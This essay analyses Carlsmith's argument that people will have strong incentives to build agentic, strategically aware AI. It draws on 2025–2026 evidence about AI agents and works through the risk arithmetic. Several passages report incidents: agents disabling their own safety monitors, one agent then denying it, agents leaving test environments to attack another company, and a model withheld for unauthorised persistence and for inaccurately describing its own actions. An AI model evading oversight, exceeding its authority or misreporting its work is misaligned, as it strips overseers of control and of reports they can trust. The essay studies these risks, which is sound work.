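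Garfinkel also said the most helpful evidence would be models that perform dramatically better when they get more "time to think". Language models that reason at length before answering, which companies began to sell in 2024, come close to this. However, their developers deliberately trained them to reason this way, so they are better evidence that people want the ability than that it emerges without such training.

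On the byproducts argument, Carlsmith thinks that the more useful planning is, the more likely it is to emerge unintentionally, because training favours whatever improves performance. If planning turned out to be useless for most tasks, training would rarely produce it by accident, and the argument from available techniques would probably be weaker too. The three arguments are therefore not independent, and a reader who doubts the usefulness argument should be somewhat more doubtful about the other two.

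### Reasons to expect other kinds of system

Before making his own case, Carlsmith lists five reasons to think that an automated economy might rely on systems that aren't strategically aware planners, drawing heavily on an unpublished list by Garfinkel.

- Many tasks, such as translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond, don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level AI systems had reached in 2021. Perhaps all or most of the tasks involved in automating advanced capabilities will be like this.
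- Specialisation often pays, as it does among factory workers, and a highly specialised system may have less need to plan or to understand its wider situation.
- The AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which may be a clue about which systems will matter economically.
- If planning and strategic awareness are dangerous, the danger gives people a reason to build something else.
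- Planning and strategic awareness may go along with whatever makes a being matter morally. Some people might avoid building systems that they could wrong.

The evidence from 2021 was always ambiguous because, according to Carlsmith, it partly reflected what people could build at the time. It is weaker now that companies sell AI agents, whether or not those agents are strategically aware.

The danger and the moral concerns would discourage only people who care about them, and Carlsmith says not everyone will care equally about either. Danger is the stronger deterrent because a firm that has to pay for the damage its system does has a commercial reason to prefer a safer one. But the worst outcome Carlsmith considers would mostly harm people outside the firm, including people not yet born, so the firm's accounts would understate the harm.

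That leaves the first two reasons, which are about what the work requires. Carlsmith's remaining doubt is mainly about this too. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the premise is false, because planning combined with strategic awareness might not be very useful, even for tasks that seem to call for it. Neural networks that don't really plan might then do the work, or collections of specialised systems that don't add up to an APS system. If the premise is false, he says, non-APS systems are "basically the only game in town", but he expects them to have a large part in the economy either way. They might even help people manage the risk from APS systems.

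The philosopher David Thorstad, another of the reviewers, was far more sceptical and gave the premise a probability of 20 per cent. He wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness a system needs. A hacking program, for example, might plan attacks across computer networks while understanding nothing about elections, armies or money. If that is enough for strategic awareness, the incentives to build APS systems are easy to see. If strategic awareness requires a much broader understanding of power, a company could have strong incentives to build AI agents but not APS systems.

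### Drexler's services and the company with no planner in it

Drexler's alternative, set out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, is a future in which AI reaches and passes human ability through a growing range of specialised services, each of which performs bounded tasks. These tasks include developing further services, so progress could be very fast without any single, general agent behind it. On this view, a company can buy accounting, design and advertising services separately and has little reason to use one general agent to run everything.

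Carlsmith cites Drexler as disagreeing with him about usefulness. He replies that many of Drexler's arguments are about agents that improve themselves or pursue "unbounded" goals, which the incentives premise doesn't require. To that extent the two views are compatible, since some of the services could plan for as long as each task lasts. The views conflict if none of the services plans, and the question is then whether such services can together form a system that plans.

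Carlsmith shows how they can with an example in which four specialised systems take over a chief executive's long-term planning. Suppose a firm that makes hearing aids uses one system to generate plans, one to predict earnings, one to predict whether human judges would approve, and one to divide up the work. One round might look as follows, with invented figures.

| Plan | Predicted earnings | Predicted verdict of the judges |
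|---|---|---|
| Open a second factory | £40 million | Acceptable |
| Buy the only maker of a battery that rival firms need | £90 million | Acceptable |
| Conceal a safety fault until the next product is out | £120 million | Unacceptable |

The firm buys the battery maker. This purchase was not a goal of the system that predicts earnings, which would have produced the same figures if nobody had ever acted on them. The system that predicts the verdict was only estimating what some people would say, and the system that divides up the work would have divided up any other plan too. The generator is closest to being a planner, since it looks for plans that the earnings predictor will rate highly, but generating a plan is not the same as agentic planning. Yet the four together used a model of the world to find a profitable course of action and then carried it out. They also gained the firm some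 power over its rivals, although none of them was predicting power.

The objective comes from how the parts fit together. If the firm replaced the earnings predictor with one that predicts workplace accidents, and chose the plan with the lowest figure, it would start to plan for safety, even though the other three systems were unchanged. If the battery maker's workers went on strike, the system would look for another profitable plan, much as a human chief executive would. Asking what the firm believes and what it is trying to achieve would help someone predict its behaviour, which is the standard Carlsmith uses for agentic planning in any system.

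In this example modularity moves agency from the parts to the whole, because the designers set out to replace a planner and built a system that does a planner's job. A bottling plant is also modular, with separate machines that fill, cap and label, but it doesn't plan, because none of its machines compares possible outcomes for the others to act on. A modular economy could resemble either the bottling plant or the hearing-aid firm, so its modularity wouldn't settle whether the incentives premise was true.

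Modularity makes it easier to put a person into the loop. A human director could read the plans herself, replacing the system that predicts the judges' verdict. Carlsmith thinks this might be a valuable check, but only if her decisions constrain what the firm does. If she approves two hundred plans a day without reading them, the firm would behave the same way with a machine in her place. He expects competition to push in that direction, because a slow human will increasingly hold back a fast system. Drexler disagrees, and this may be the most important difference between them, since it determines whether modular systems will keep the human involvement that makes them reassuring. There may also be pressure to merge the machines. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* remarks that parts developed together should work better than parts mixed and matched, though it is hard to say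 how much better.

Garfinkel thinks AI systems will probably be quite modular. He told Open Philanthropy that engineering is collective work. Thousands of people with different skills, using many separate pieces of software, developed the International Space Station, and he doesn't think it safe to assume that one large neural network would replace them all. He accepts that a collection of systems may plan when none of its members does, but he suspects that the difference between a unified planner and a collective one is extremely important for safety. Understanding a collective planner might be more like understanding a large institution than decoding a neural network. Any misalignment might come from how people connected the parts, and research on training a single model might not help much with that. On balance he is more optimistic about a world in which only the collective seeks power,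 and Carlsmith agrees. Garfinkel suggested defining APS systems to exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models.

Carlsmith was reluctant to do that because he didn't want readers to conclude that none of his worries apply if AI is modular. He also doubted that modularity means much by itself. A single neural network might turn out to have specialised regions, and this would help only if it made the network easier to understand or control. But he conceded that Garfinkel had a point about predicting collective agents. Google is an agent in some sense, but someone who predicts its behaviour by imagining a very large human will often be wrong.

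This concession weakens the premise a little. People may have strong incentives to build collective planners, as the hearing-aid firm suggests, but Carlsmith's argument requires those planners to be the ones his later premises describe. If only collections of services plan, and they behave more like Google than like a person, the incentives premise could be true, but the later premises would need separate arguments about how institutions seek power.

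### An incentive is not yet a machine

Even if Carlsmith is right about all of this, the incentives premise implies only that people will have strong reasons to build APS systems, not that anyone will build one. Drug companies would have a strong incentive to sell untested medicines if the law allowed it, but regulators mostly stop them. Carlsmith's opening statement of the argument refers to incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, while the version to which he assigns 80 per cent mentions only building, but both are claims about incentives.

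The timelines and alignment difficulty premises don't imply that anyone will build APS systems either, since they are about what people could build and how hard it would be to make it safe. The first three premises could therefore all be true even if nobody ever switched on an APS system. Carlsmith's probabilities for them multiply to about 21 per cent, which is the probability he gives to such systems being feasible, attractive to build and hard to make safe.

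The high-impact failures premise, which begins "Some deployed APS systems", is the first to require that anyone build the systems. Carlsmith's 65 per cent for that premise covers the systems being built and deployed, some of them seeking power in unintended ways, and the damage exceeding a trillion dollars. Since the damage can't happen without deployment, his credence in deployment, given the first three premises, must be at least 65 per cent. If it were 90 per cent, his credence in the damage given deployment would be about 72 per cent (0.65 / 0.9). He doesn't give the two figures separately.

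People could also build such systems without strong incentives, such as out of scientific curiosity. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith raises that case and unintentional deployment with Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who replies that he mostly had unintentional deployment in mind. Only curiosity is an exception to the incentives premise. Unintentional deployment is compatible with strong incentives, and is instead a way for catastrophe to happen even if dangerous systems weren't attractive to deploy.

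Strong incentives to build agentic planners don't guarantee that they will be built, so doubts about the two belong under different premises. Someone who thinks planning won't be worth having should assign a lower probability to the incentives premise. Someone who thinks planning will be very valuable, but that governments will agree to ban APS systems and enforce the ban, should instead lower the probability of the high-impact failures premise. Fear of accidents bears on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, because it can make planners less attractive to build, make people hesitate to deploy them, and prompt a response to early failures. A reader who lowers the probability of the incentives premise because of this fear has to estimate the later premises assuming that incentives are strong despite it. Otherwise the same caution will be counted two or three times in the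 overall probability.

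## Whether the AI agents in use today meet the definition

When Carlsmith gave the incentives premise a probability of 80 per cent in 2021, he was predicting what people would want from machines that mostly didn't exist yet. Companies now sell products they call AI agents, so the prediction is beginning to be tested. But an APS system must have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness together, and a company can call a program an agent even if it has none of the three.

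### What companies mean by "agent"

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent when compiling *The AI Agent Index*, so they looked for four properties in systems available in 2024. Roughly, a system qualified if it could reach a goal without precise instructions, affect the world with little human involvement, act as if it were pursuing an objective, and make and carry out plans. Sixty-seven systems qualified. The last two properties are close to agentic planning, and the "as if" wording resembles Carlsmith's "close enough" standard.

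The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used products and defines these properties in terms a researcher can check. It counts a product as pursuing complex goals if it can take a general task, without step-by-step instructions, and reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar) on its own. An assistant that books a dental appointment might make three calls, to look up the free slots, check the user's diary and reserve a time. But people have booked so many appointments that a program could reproduce the usual sequence without comparing the outcomes of different sequences.

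The Index also grades autonomy on five levels, from a user who directs everything to a user who only watches. This measures how little people intervene in a product's operation, so even a thermostat would score well. Many of the business products let an employee design a workflow by choosing what triggers it and what happens next. An incoming email may then set off the whole sequence with no human involvement, which can put the workflow at the top of the scale even if the employee planned every step in advance.

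The commercial sense of the word and Carlsmith's sense therefore come apart in both directions.

| System | Sold as an agent? | Agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, the program that plays board games and Atari games | No, it only plays games and can't use other programs | Yes |
| A workflow whose steps an employee fixed in advance | Often | No, the employee did the planning |
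| A coding assistant that works for hours from a short request | Yes | Probably, while the task lasts |
| A chatbot that answers a single question | Not usually | Unclear from the answer alone |

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and didn't run experiments on the products. They say in a footnote that they use words like "pursue" as shorthand, without attributing human-like intentionality or agency to the systems. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require human-like intentionality, so the footnote isn't evidence for or against the claim that these products plan. That claim has to be judged by what the products can do.

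### What long tasks show about planning

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete by themselves come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A model that completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the two-hour tasks and hardly any of the day-long ones has a two-hour horizon, however quickly it works.

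One reason to connect this measure with planning is that, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the agents of that time seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of steps than with knowing how to do single steps. If so, time horizons have grown since then partly because agents have become better at ordering their steps, noticing failures and changing course. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

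A coding agent also does better than the thermostat when something unusual happens. Suppose someone asks it to make a program run faster, and its first change breaks another part of the program. A typical agent reads the error message, undoes the change and looks for another way to save time. An observer who assumes that the agent wants a faster program, and that it believes the error message, will predict most of this correctly. Carlsmith's standard requires roughly this kind of successful prediction in unexpected situations.

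The early increases in time horizons are weaker evidence of improved planning than the later ones, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

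METR lists several ways in which its original tasks differed from real work, and Witkin quotes them in criticizing METR in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score all the tasks automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgments. The tasks involve no other autonomous agents to cooperate or compete with. Few require the agent to make a limited resource go far, and few are unforgiving of mistakes. These omissions matter more for Carlsmith's purposes than for most others, because his case for planning was strongest for work with scarce resources and few chances to try again, and because business, politics and war all involve other agents.

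### The case that today's agents fall short

A critic can use those omissions to make a strong case that coding agents, like Garfinkel's AlphaGo without look-ahead, may succeed through extensive practice rather than planning. Developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best where a computer can check them, as in coding and mathematics. A model that has practised on enormous numbers of checkable problems may have learned many routines and a habit of trying another when one fails.

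If that is right, models should do worse on tasks they have had little practice with, and in several tests they do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and included longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests for AI models. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, as Newsroom America reports, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

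METR has also measured what happens when resources are limited. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that the human contestants spend about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and most of that time goes on ideas that fail. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. For budgets above about $3,300 at the very most, people gave better value than any of the models. This contest resembles the laboratory with twenty ideas and money for three, since the skill lies largely in deciding what to try. (The newest models might do better.)

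The gap also appears in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work.

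All of this is good evidence that agents plan poorly, or plan well only over short horizons. It is weaker evidence that they don't plan, because Carlsmith's clause sets no minimum quality for planning. A person who plans a journey and misses the train has still planned it. MuZero also counts as a planner, although it learned by playing the same games repeatedly. Choosing among practised routines is closer to planning when the choice depends on what each routine would achieve in the present situation, and people do much of their planning this way.

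The best coding agents therefore probably meet the agentic planning clause on tasks of a few hours. They are less likely to meet it on the open-ended tasks on which Carlsmith based his argument from usefulness. METR's results on those tasks suggest that the agents are capable but need someone else to decide what is worth doing. If that persisted, companies might keep people in charge of strategy for much longer than Carlsmith expected, and might never build systems that fully automate it.

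### Whether AI beats the best humans at tasks that bring power

Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list of such tasks, and it is the one on which AI has been most clearly compared with human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run by a team mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

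The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than the control conversation did, but the AI systems moved it more. The table gives the AI systems' lead over each group in the first two experiments, in percentage points.

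| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI limited to human typing speed and message length | 0.0 |

In the last experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

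Taken at face value, these results satisfy the advanced capability clause for one task, but it is less clear how much power that task brings. The participants had agreed to take part, the conversations were all in text, and the policy experiments measured opinion immediately afterward. These conditions differ from those of a televised debate. However, a political campaign could use such a system to hold a very large number of conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a misaligned system could try to persuade the people responsible for auditing it.

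The bottom row of the table is relevant to the smuggling charge. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers removed that difference, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers had also told the AI to use a strategy that relies on supplying a lot of information. So the AI seems to have won by producing relevant facts very fast, which doesn't obviously require comparing possible replies and predicting their effects. In that respect, the AI looks a lot like the imagined letter-writing program. This somewhat supports the critics, since it suggests that at least one ability that brings power may not require an agentic planner.

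The pattern is different in scientific research. METR spent eleven weeks studying how AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Staff with access to the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. However, people remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. METR's conclusions, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concern progress on "well-specified tasks", and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3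 times.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Even if the estimates are right, a research group that works twice as fast with AI assistants hasn't automated research almost fully, as the clause requires. There are striking individual results, though. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859, with the help of a research version of Claude. It also reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified the proof. But a mathematician took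 part, and pure mathematics gives its practitioners little power.

Hacking is an in-between case. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack took competence and persistence, and the agents acted without a person directing each step. But one successful attack doesn't show that they are better than the best human hackers, who also carry out such attacks.

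Today's AI systems thus meet the capability clause in persuasion, but with little sign of planning. They show much more sign of planning in research and hacking, where it isn't clear that they meet the capability clause. An APS system would have to meet the clause and plan in the same task, and the July attack may be the closest any public case has come to that.

### What the 2026 incidents reveal about strategic awareness

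A language model can explain in detail what happens when a company gains a monopoly or when an operator shuts down a server. Nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which their developers train on very broad collections of text. That weakens Thorstad's doubt that companies would want planners with such broad knowledge. Companies have mostly built agents by giving tools to a general model, much as Carlsmith's argument from available techniques suggested.

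Strategic awareness requires a system to use its knowledge of politics when it plans. The same model holds that knowledge and writes the agent's plans, which suggests that the plans draw on the knowledge but does not prove it. People often know useful facts but fail to think of them at the right moment, and a model may do the same.

The incidents of 2026 could in principle settle whether today's agents meet the definition, since an agent that protects itself from oversight has to represent oversight in some way. According to The Korea Times, OpenAI disclosed in October that two agents doing internal coding work had disabled or weakened systems that monitored them. One of them then denied it, and the other had apparently read an unrelated instruction too broadly. OpenAI said it had not yet determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

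On the first explanation, the agent treats the monitor like any other software that gets in the way of the job, and it may not represent what the monitor is for. On the second, it understands that people use the monitor to watch and stop it, and acts on that understanding. The agent's conduct in a single case could fit either explanation. Even the denial is ambiguous, because a model can give a false account of its work without intending to hide anything. Comparing many cases would help. If agents switched off monitors noticeably more often than equally inconvenient software unrelated to oversight, the first explanation would look weak. OpenAI has seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, but a count of those means little without a similar count for other software.

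OpenAI's decision not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model raises the same difficulty. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, adds that the model did worse in tests of whether it described its own actions accurately and stayed within the scope its user had authorised.

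Persistence of this kind is decent evidence of agentic planning, because a system that keeps looking for ways to finish a job, including ways its user hasn't permitted, behaves as though the finished job guides its choices. It is weaker evidence of strategic awareness. An agent that exceeds its authority to finish a coding task may know that its users would object and go ahead anyway, or it may represent the code very well but barely represent its users' control over its actions.

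On a lenient reading, then, today's leading agents already have some strategic awareness, because they plan with models that contain the relevant knowledge. A strict reading requires them to use that knowledge when they plan. The public evidence doesn't establish whether they do, and the company with the fullest records of the incidents couldn't determine this either.

### What firms buy and what they hold back

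The evidence about incentives is stronger, because it concerns what people pay for and how they behave. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. They also cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. That figure includes organisations that were only experimenting, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The survey also used "AI agents" in the commercial sense, so some of those agents were presumably workflows that do no planning.

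OpenAI's figures for its own staff are more informative, because these researchers know what the tools can do and use them for planning-like work. At public prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These answers were hypothetical, but even 20 per cent of a team's staff would be a lot to give up for a tool with a success rate under 50 per cent on half-day tasks.

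The evidence for Branwen's claim that people don't really want advice is mixed. METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic came mainly from AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. Many of the products in the Index also ask for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as payments, so people evidently want some control. But an assistant that plans a piece of work and stops to ask permission is still an agentic planner, so the demand for supervision doesn't reduce the demand for planning.

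The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that companies can resist these incentives. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September and paused training of its most advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November and delayed the start of its next training run by six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, so it had an unusually strong reason to avoid bad news.

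A company loses money by holding back a product only if people want it, so a costly delay is evidence that the incentive exists. It also suggests that fear of accidents can outweigh the incentive for a while. But the delays have been short so far. Exame reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Keeping a model inside is a much weaker measure than stopping training, because the company can still use the model for research. METR traced the acceleration at Anthropic largely to models that the public can't buy.

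Most of this evidence is therefore about whether people will deploy dangerous systems, which belongs to the high-impact failures premise. Planners would become less attractive to build only if developers expected the danger to last and buyers or regulators to penalise it. Seven weeks is too short a time to show that they expect this.

### A range for the incentives premise

The incentives premise assumes that APS systems are feasible. If today's agents can't yet design a useful test or choose a good research direction, that is a reason to expect APS systems later, which makes the timelines premise less likely. It would make the incentives premise less likely only if people had found another way to get the same work done. Persuasion may be such a case, since generating text quickly without planning seems to be enough. But for research and software, companies are paying for systems that carry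 out longer and longer tasks by themselves.

One way to estimate the probability of this premise is to split it in two. The first part is that, if APS systems are feasible, people will have strong incentives to use agentic planners for some of the tasks that bring power. Given the record of 2025 and 2026, 90 to 98 per cent seems reasonable. The second part is that these planners will also be strategically aware. General models already have the knowledge, and planning about business or security has to take other people's power into account, so 85 to 95 per cent seems fair. Multiplying the low figures gives about 77 per cent and the high ones about 93 per cent. A range of 75 to 95 per cent allows for some error in these estimates. Carlsmith's 80 per cent is in the lower part of that range.

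Strategic awareness is the most doubtful clause. Customers don't ask for it, it comes with the general models that companies use for other reasons, and investigators can't yet tell whether agents act on it. A reader who takes the strict reading and gives useful planners an even chance of satisfying it should put the premise at a little under 50 per cent. To reach Thorstad's 20 per cent, a reader would have to give that clause alone a chance of about one in five, or believe that companies will lose interest in planners they now pay a great deal to use.

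## How much of the estimated risk depends on the agency premise

Replacing Carlsmith's 80 per cent for incentives with another figure changes his overall estimate of about 5 per cent. The size of the change is easy to calculate, but it is less clear whether this shows that the risk depends on agency, because "depends" has two senses here.

A house fire requires oxygen, but an insurer estimating the chance of a fire looks at the wiring and ignores the oxygen. Nobody doubts that the house contains oxygen, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

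In the first sense, the catastrophe that Carlsmith describes depends entirely on agency. His fourth premise concerns deployed APS systems, so if nobody ever builds one, that catastrophe cannot happen, however likely the other premises are. A government that could reliably stop anyone from building such systems would remove nearly all of the estimated 5 per cent risk.

In the second sense, the question is how far doubt about agency lowers the estimate. Carlsmith's total is 5 per cent instead of 100 because he has doubts at six points, and agency is one of them. This is the sense that matters for the smuggling charge, because someone who assumes agency without defending it leaves out that doubt and overstates the risk by the amount the doubt would have lowered it.

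### Changing the incentives figure

Most of the explicit doubt about agency is in the incentives premise. The other five credences multiply to 6.4 per cent (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), so the total risk is 6.4 per cent times the credence a reader gives that premise. The reader can change that credence without changing the later ones, because they are all conditional on the incentives being strong.

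| Incentives premise | Total | Who might give this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4% | Someone who takes agency for granted |
| 95% | 6.1% | An optimistic reader of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 about what companies build |
| 80% | 5.1% | Carlsmith in 2021 |
| 75% | 4.8% | A cautious reader of the same evidence |
| 50% | 3.2% | Someone who doubts that useful planners will act on what they know about power |
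| 20% | 1.3% | Thorstad |

If Carlsmith had assumed agency, by treating it as certain that people will want APS systems once they can build them, his total would have been 6.4 per cent. That is 1.3 percentage points, or a quarter, higher than his actual estimate. The difference is small compared with the variation he reports in his own central estimate, which moves between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind.

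Raising the 80 per cent estimate to certainty would increase the total risk by only a quarter, while lowering it could reduce the total to zero. However, only a large reduction would substantially change the conclusion. To bring the total under 1 per cent by changing this premise alone, a critic would have to put it below about 16 per cent, which is lower than Thorstad's estimate.

### Comparing the six premises

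The total is a product, so it is equally sensitive to a proportional change in any premise's probability. Halving the incentives figure from 80 to 40 per cent halves the total, and so does halving alignment difficulty from 40 to 20.

The premises differ in how much they can raise the total. Becoming certain of a premise with credence p multiplies the total by 1/p, the largest increase that premise can produce. That factor is 1.25 for incentives (1/0.80) and 2.5 for alignment difficulty (1/0.40). A reader who became certain that APS systems are hard to make safe would therefore raise the total to 12.8 per cent, twice the figure for a reader who became certain about agency.

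Another way to compare them is to divide up the fall from 100 per cent to 5.1 per cent. A credence of 50 per cent halves the total once, one of 25 per cent halves it twice, and one of 80 per cent amounts to about a third of a halving. The six credences together come to 4.28 halvings, of which incentives supply 0.32, or 7.5 per cent. (The number of halvings is the logarithm of the credence to base 2, with the minus sign removed. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is why the shares in the last column add up to 100, apart from rounding.)

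| Premise | Credence | Total if it were certain | Halvings | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% | 0.62 | 14.5% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 0.32 | 7.5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% | 1.32 | 30.9% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% | 0.62 | 14.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 1.32 | 30.9% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 0.07 | 1.7% |

Carlsmith's alignment difficulty and disempowerment premises together account for more than 60 per cent of the fall in probability. His estimate is low mainly because he thinks people may make these systems safe, or regain control of them after a disaster. The incentives premise contributes less than any other except the catastrophe premise.

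Agency looks more important when we count the futures that go well. In an appendix, Carlsmith lists six ways for things to go well, each assuming that the earlier ones haven't happened. His figures imply that out of 100 possible futures, APS systems never become feasible in 35, and in 13 they are feasible but nobody has strong incentives to build them. In another 31, safe systems are not much harder to build, in 7 there are no high-impact failures, and in 8 people contain the failures. In fewer than one, humanity loses power but this isn't a catastrophe. Weak incentives therefore account for 13 of the 95 safe futures, or nearly 14 per cent.

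This figure is higher because of the order of the premises. The incentives premise comes second, so its failure accounts even for futures in which a later premise would also have failed. If it came last and all the credences stayed the same, its failure would account for only 1.3 futures in 100. The number of halvings doesn't depend on the order, so it is the fairer measure of how much doubt each premise contributes.

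### Agency inside the timelines premise

The 7.5 per cent leaves something out, because part of the 35 per cent doubt about timelines could also be doubt about agency.

To see how much, split the 65 per cent into two factors:

0.65 = c × a

Here c is the probability that advanced capability becomes feasible, with or without planning, and a is the probability that, if it does, people can also build it into a planner with strategic awareness. Carlsmith doesn't give either figure, but c must be at least 65 per cent, because every APS system has advanced capability. Since c times a is 65 per cent, a must be at least 65 per cent too. Multiplying a by the 80 per cent for incentives gives a single factor for all the doubt about agency in the first two premises.

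| c | a | Agency factor (a × 0.80) | Share of the fall | Total if agency were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 0.80 | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 81% | 0.65 | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| 100% | 65% | 0.52 | 22% | 9.9% |

Even on the reading least favourable to Carlsmith, being certain of the agency premise would slightly less than double his total risk estimate, and more than three quarters of the reduction from certainty to his estimate would still come from the other premises.

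The sources he cites for the timelines premise suggest that his own doubt belongs near the top row. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model, which compares AI systems with the human brain and extends trends in the scale of machine learning, puts the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65 per cent. As of April 2021, the median forecast on the platform Metaculus was that the first publicly known artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2038. Depending on the wording of the question, experts surveyed in 2017 gave either more than 30 or more than 50 per cent to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066, and 3 or 10 per cent to the full automation of labour by the same year. These are all forecasts of what machines will be able to do, and none includes planning as a separate hurdle, though a machine that did every task would have to plan as well as people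 do.

Evidence from 2026 seems to support the bottom row. AI already out-persuades elite debaters in text conversations, so on a generous reading advanced capability is feasible now and c is 100 per cent. All the remaining doubt would then fall on a. But that doubt would be about whether systems that plan can also beat the best humans at something that brings power, which could equally count as doubt about capability. Coding agents already plan to some extent, so if a reader first estimates the probability that strategically aware planners are feasible, and then the probability that they will outperform experts, the first may be close to 100 per cent, with most of the doubt in the second. The 22 per cent is therefore best treated as an upper bound.

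In 2022, Carlsmith revised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Certainty about both timelines and incentives would have raised the 2021 total only to 9.9 per cent. So unless he added a good deal for scenarios outside the six premises, he must also have become more pessimistic about alignment difficulty or a later premise.

### When the incentives are weak

Multiplying by the incentives figure drops every future in which incentives are weak, although some of those futures could still go badly. A second appendix version of the argument allows an estimate of how many. It has three premises:

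- APS systems become feasible (65 per cent).
- Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy (35 per cent).
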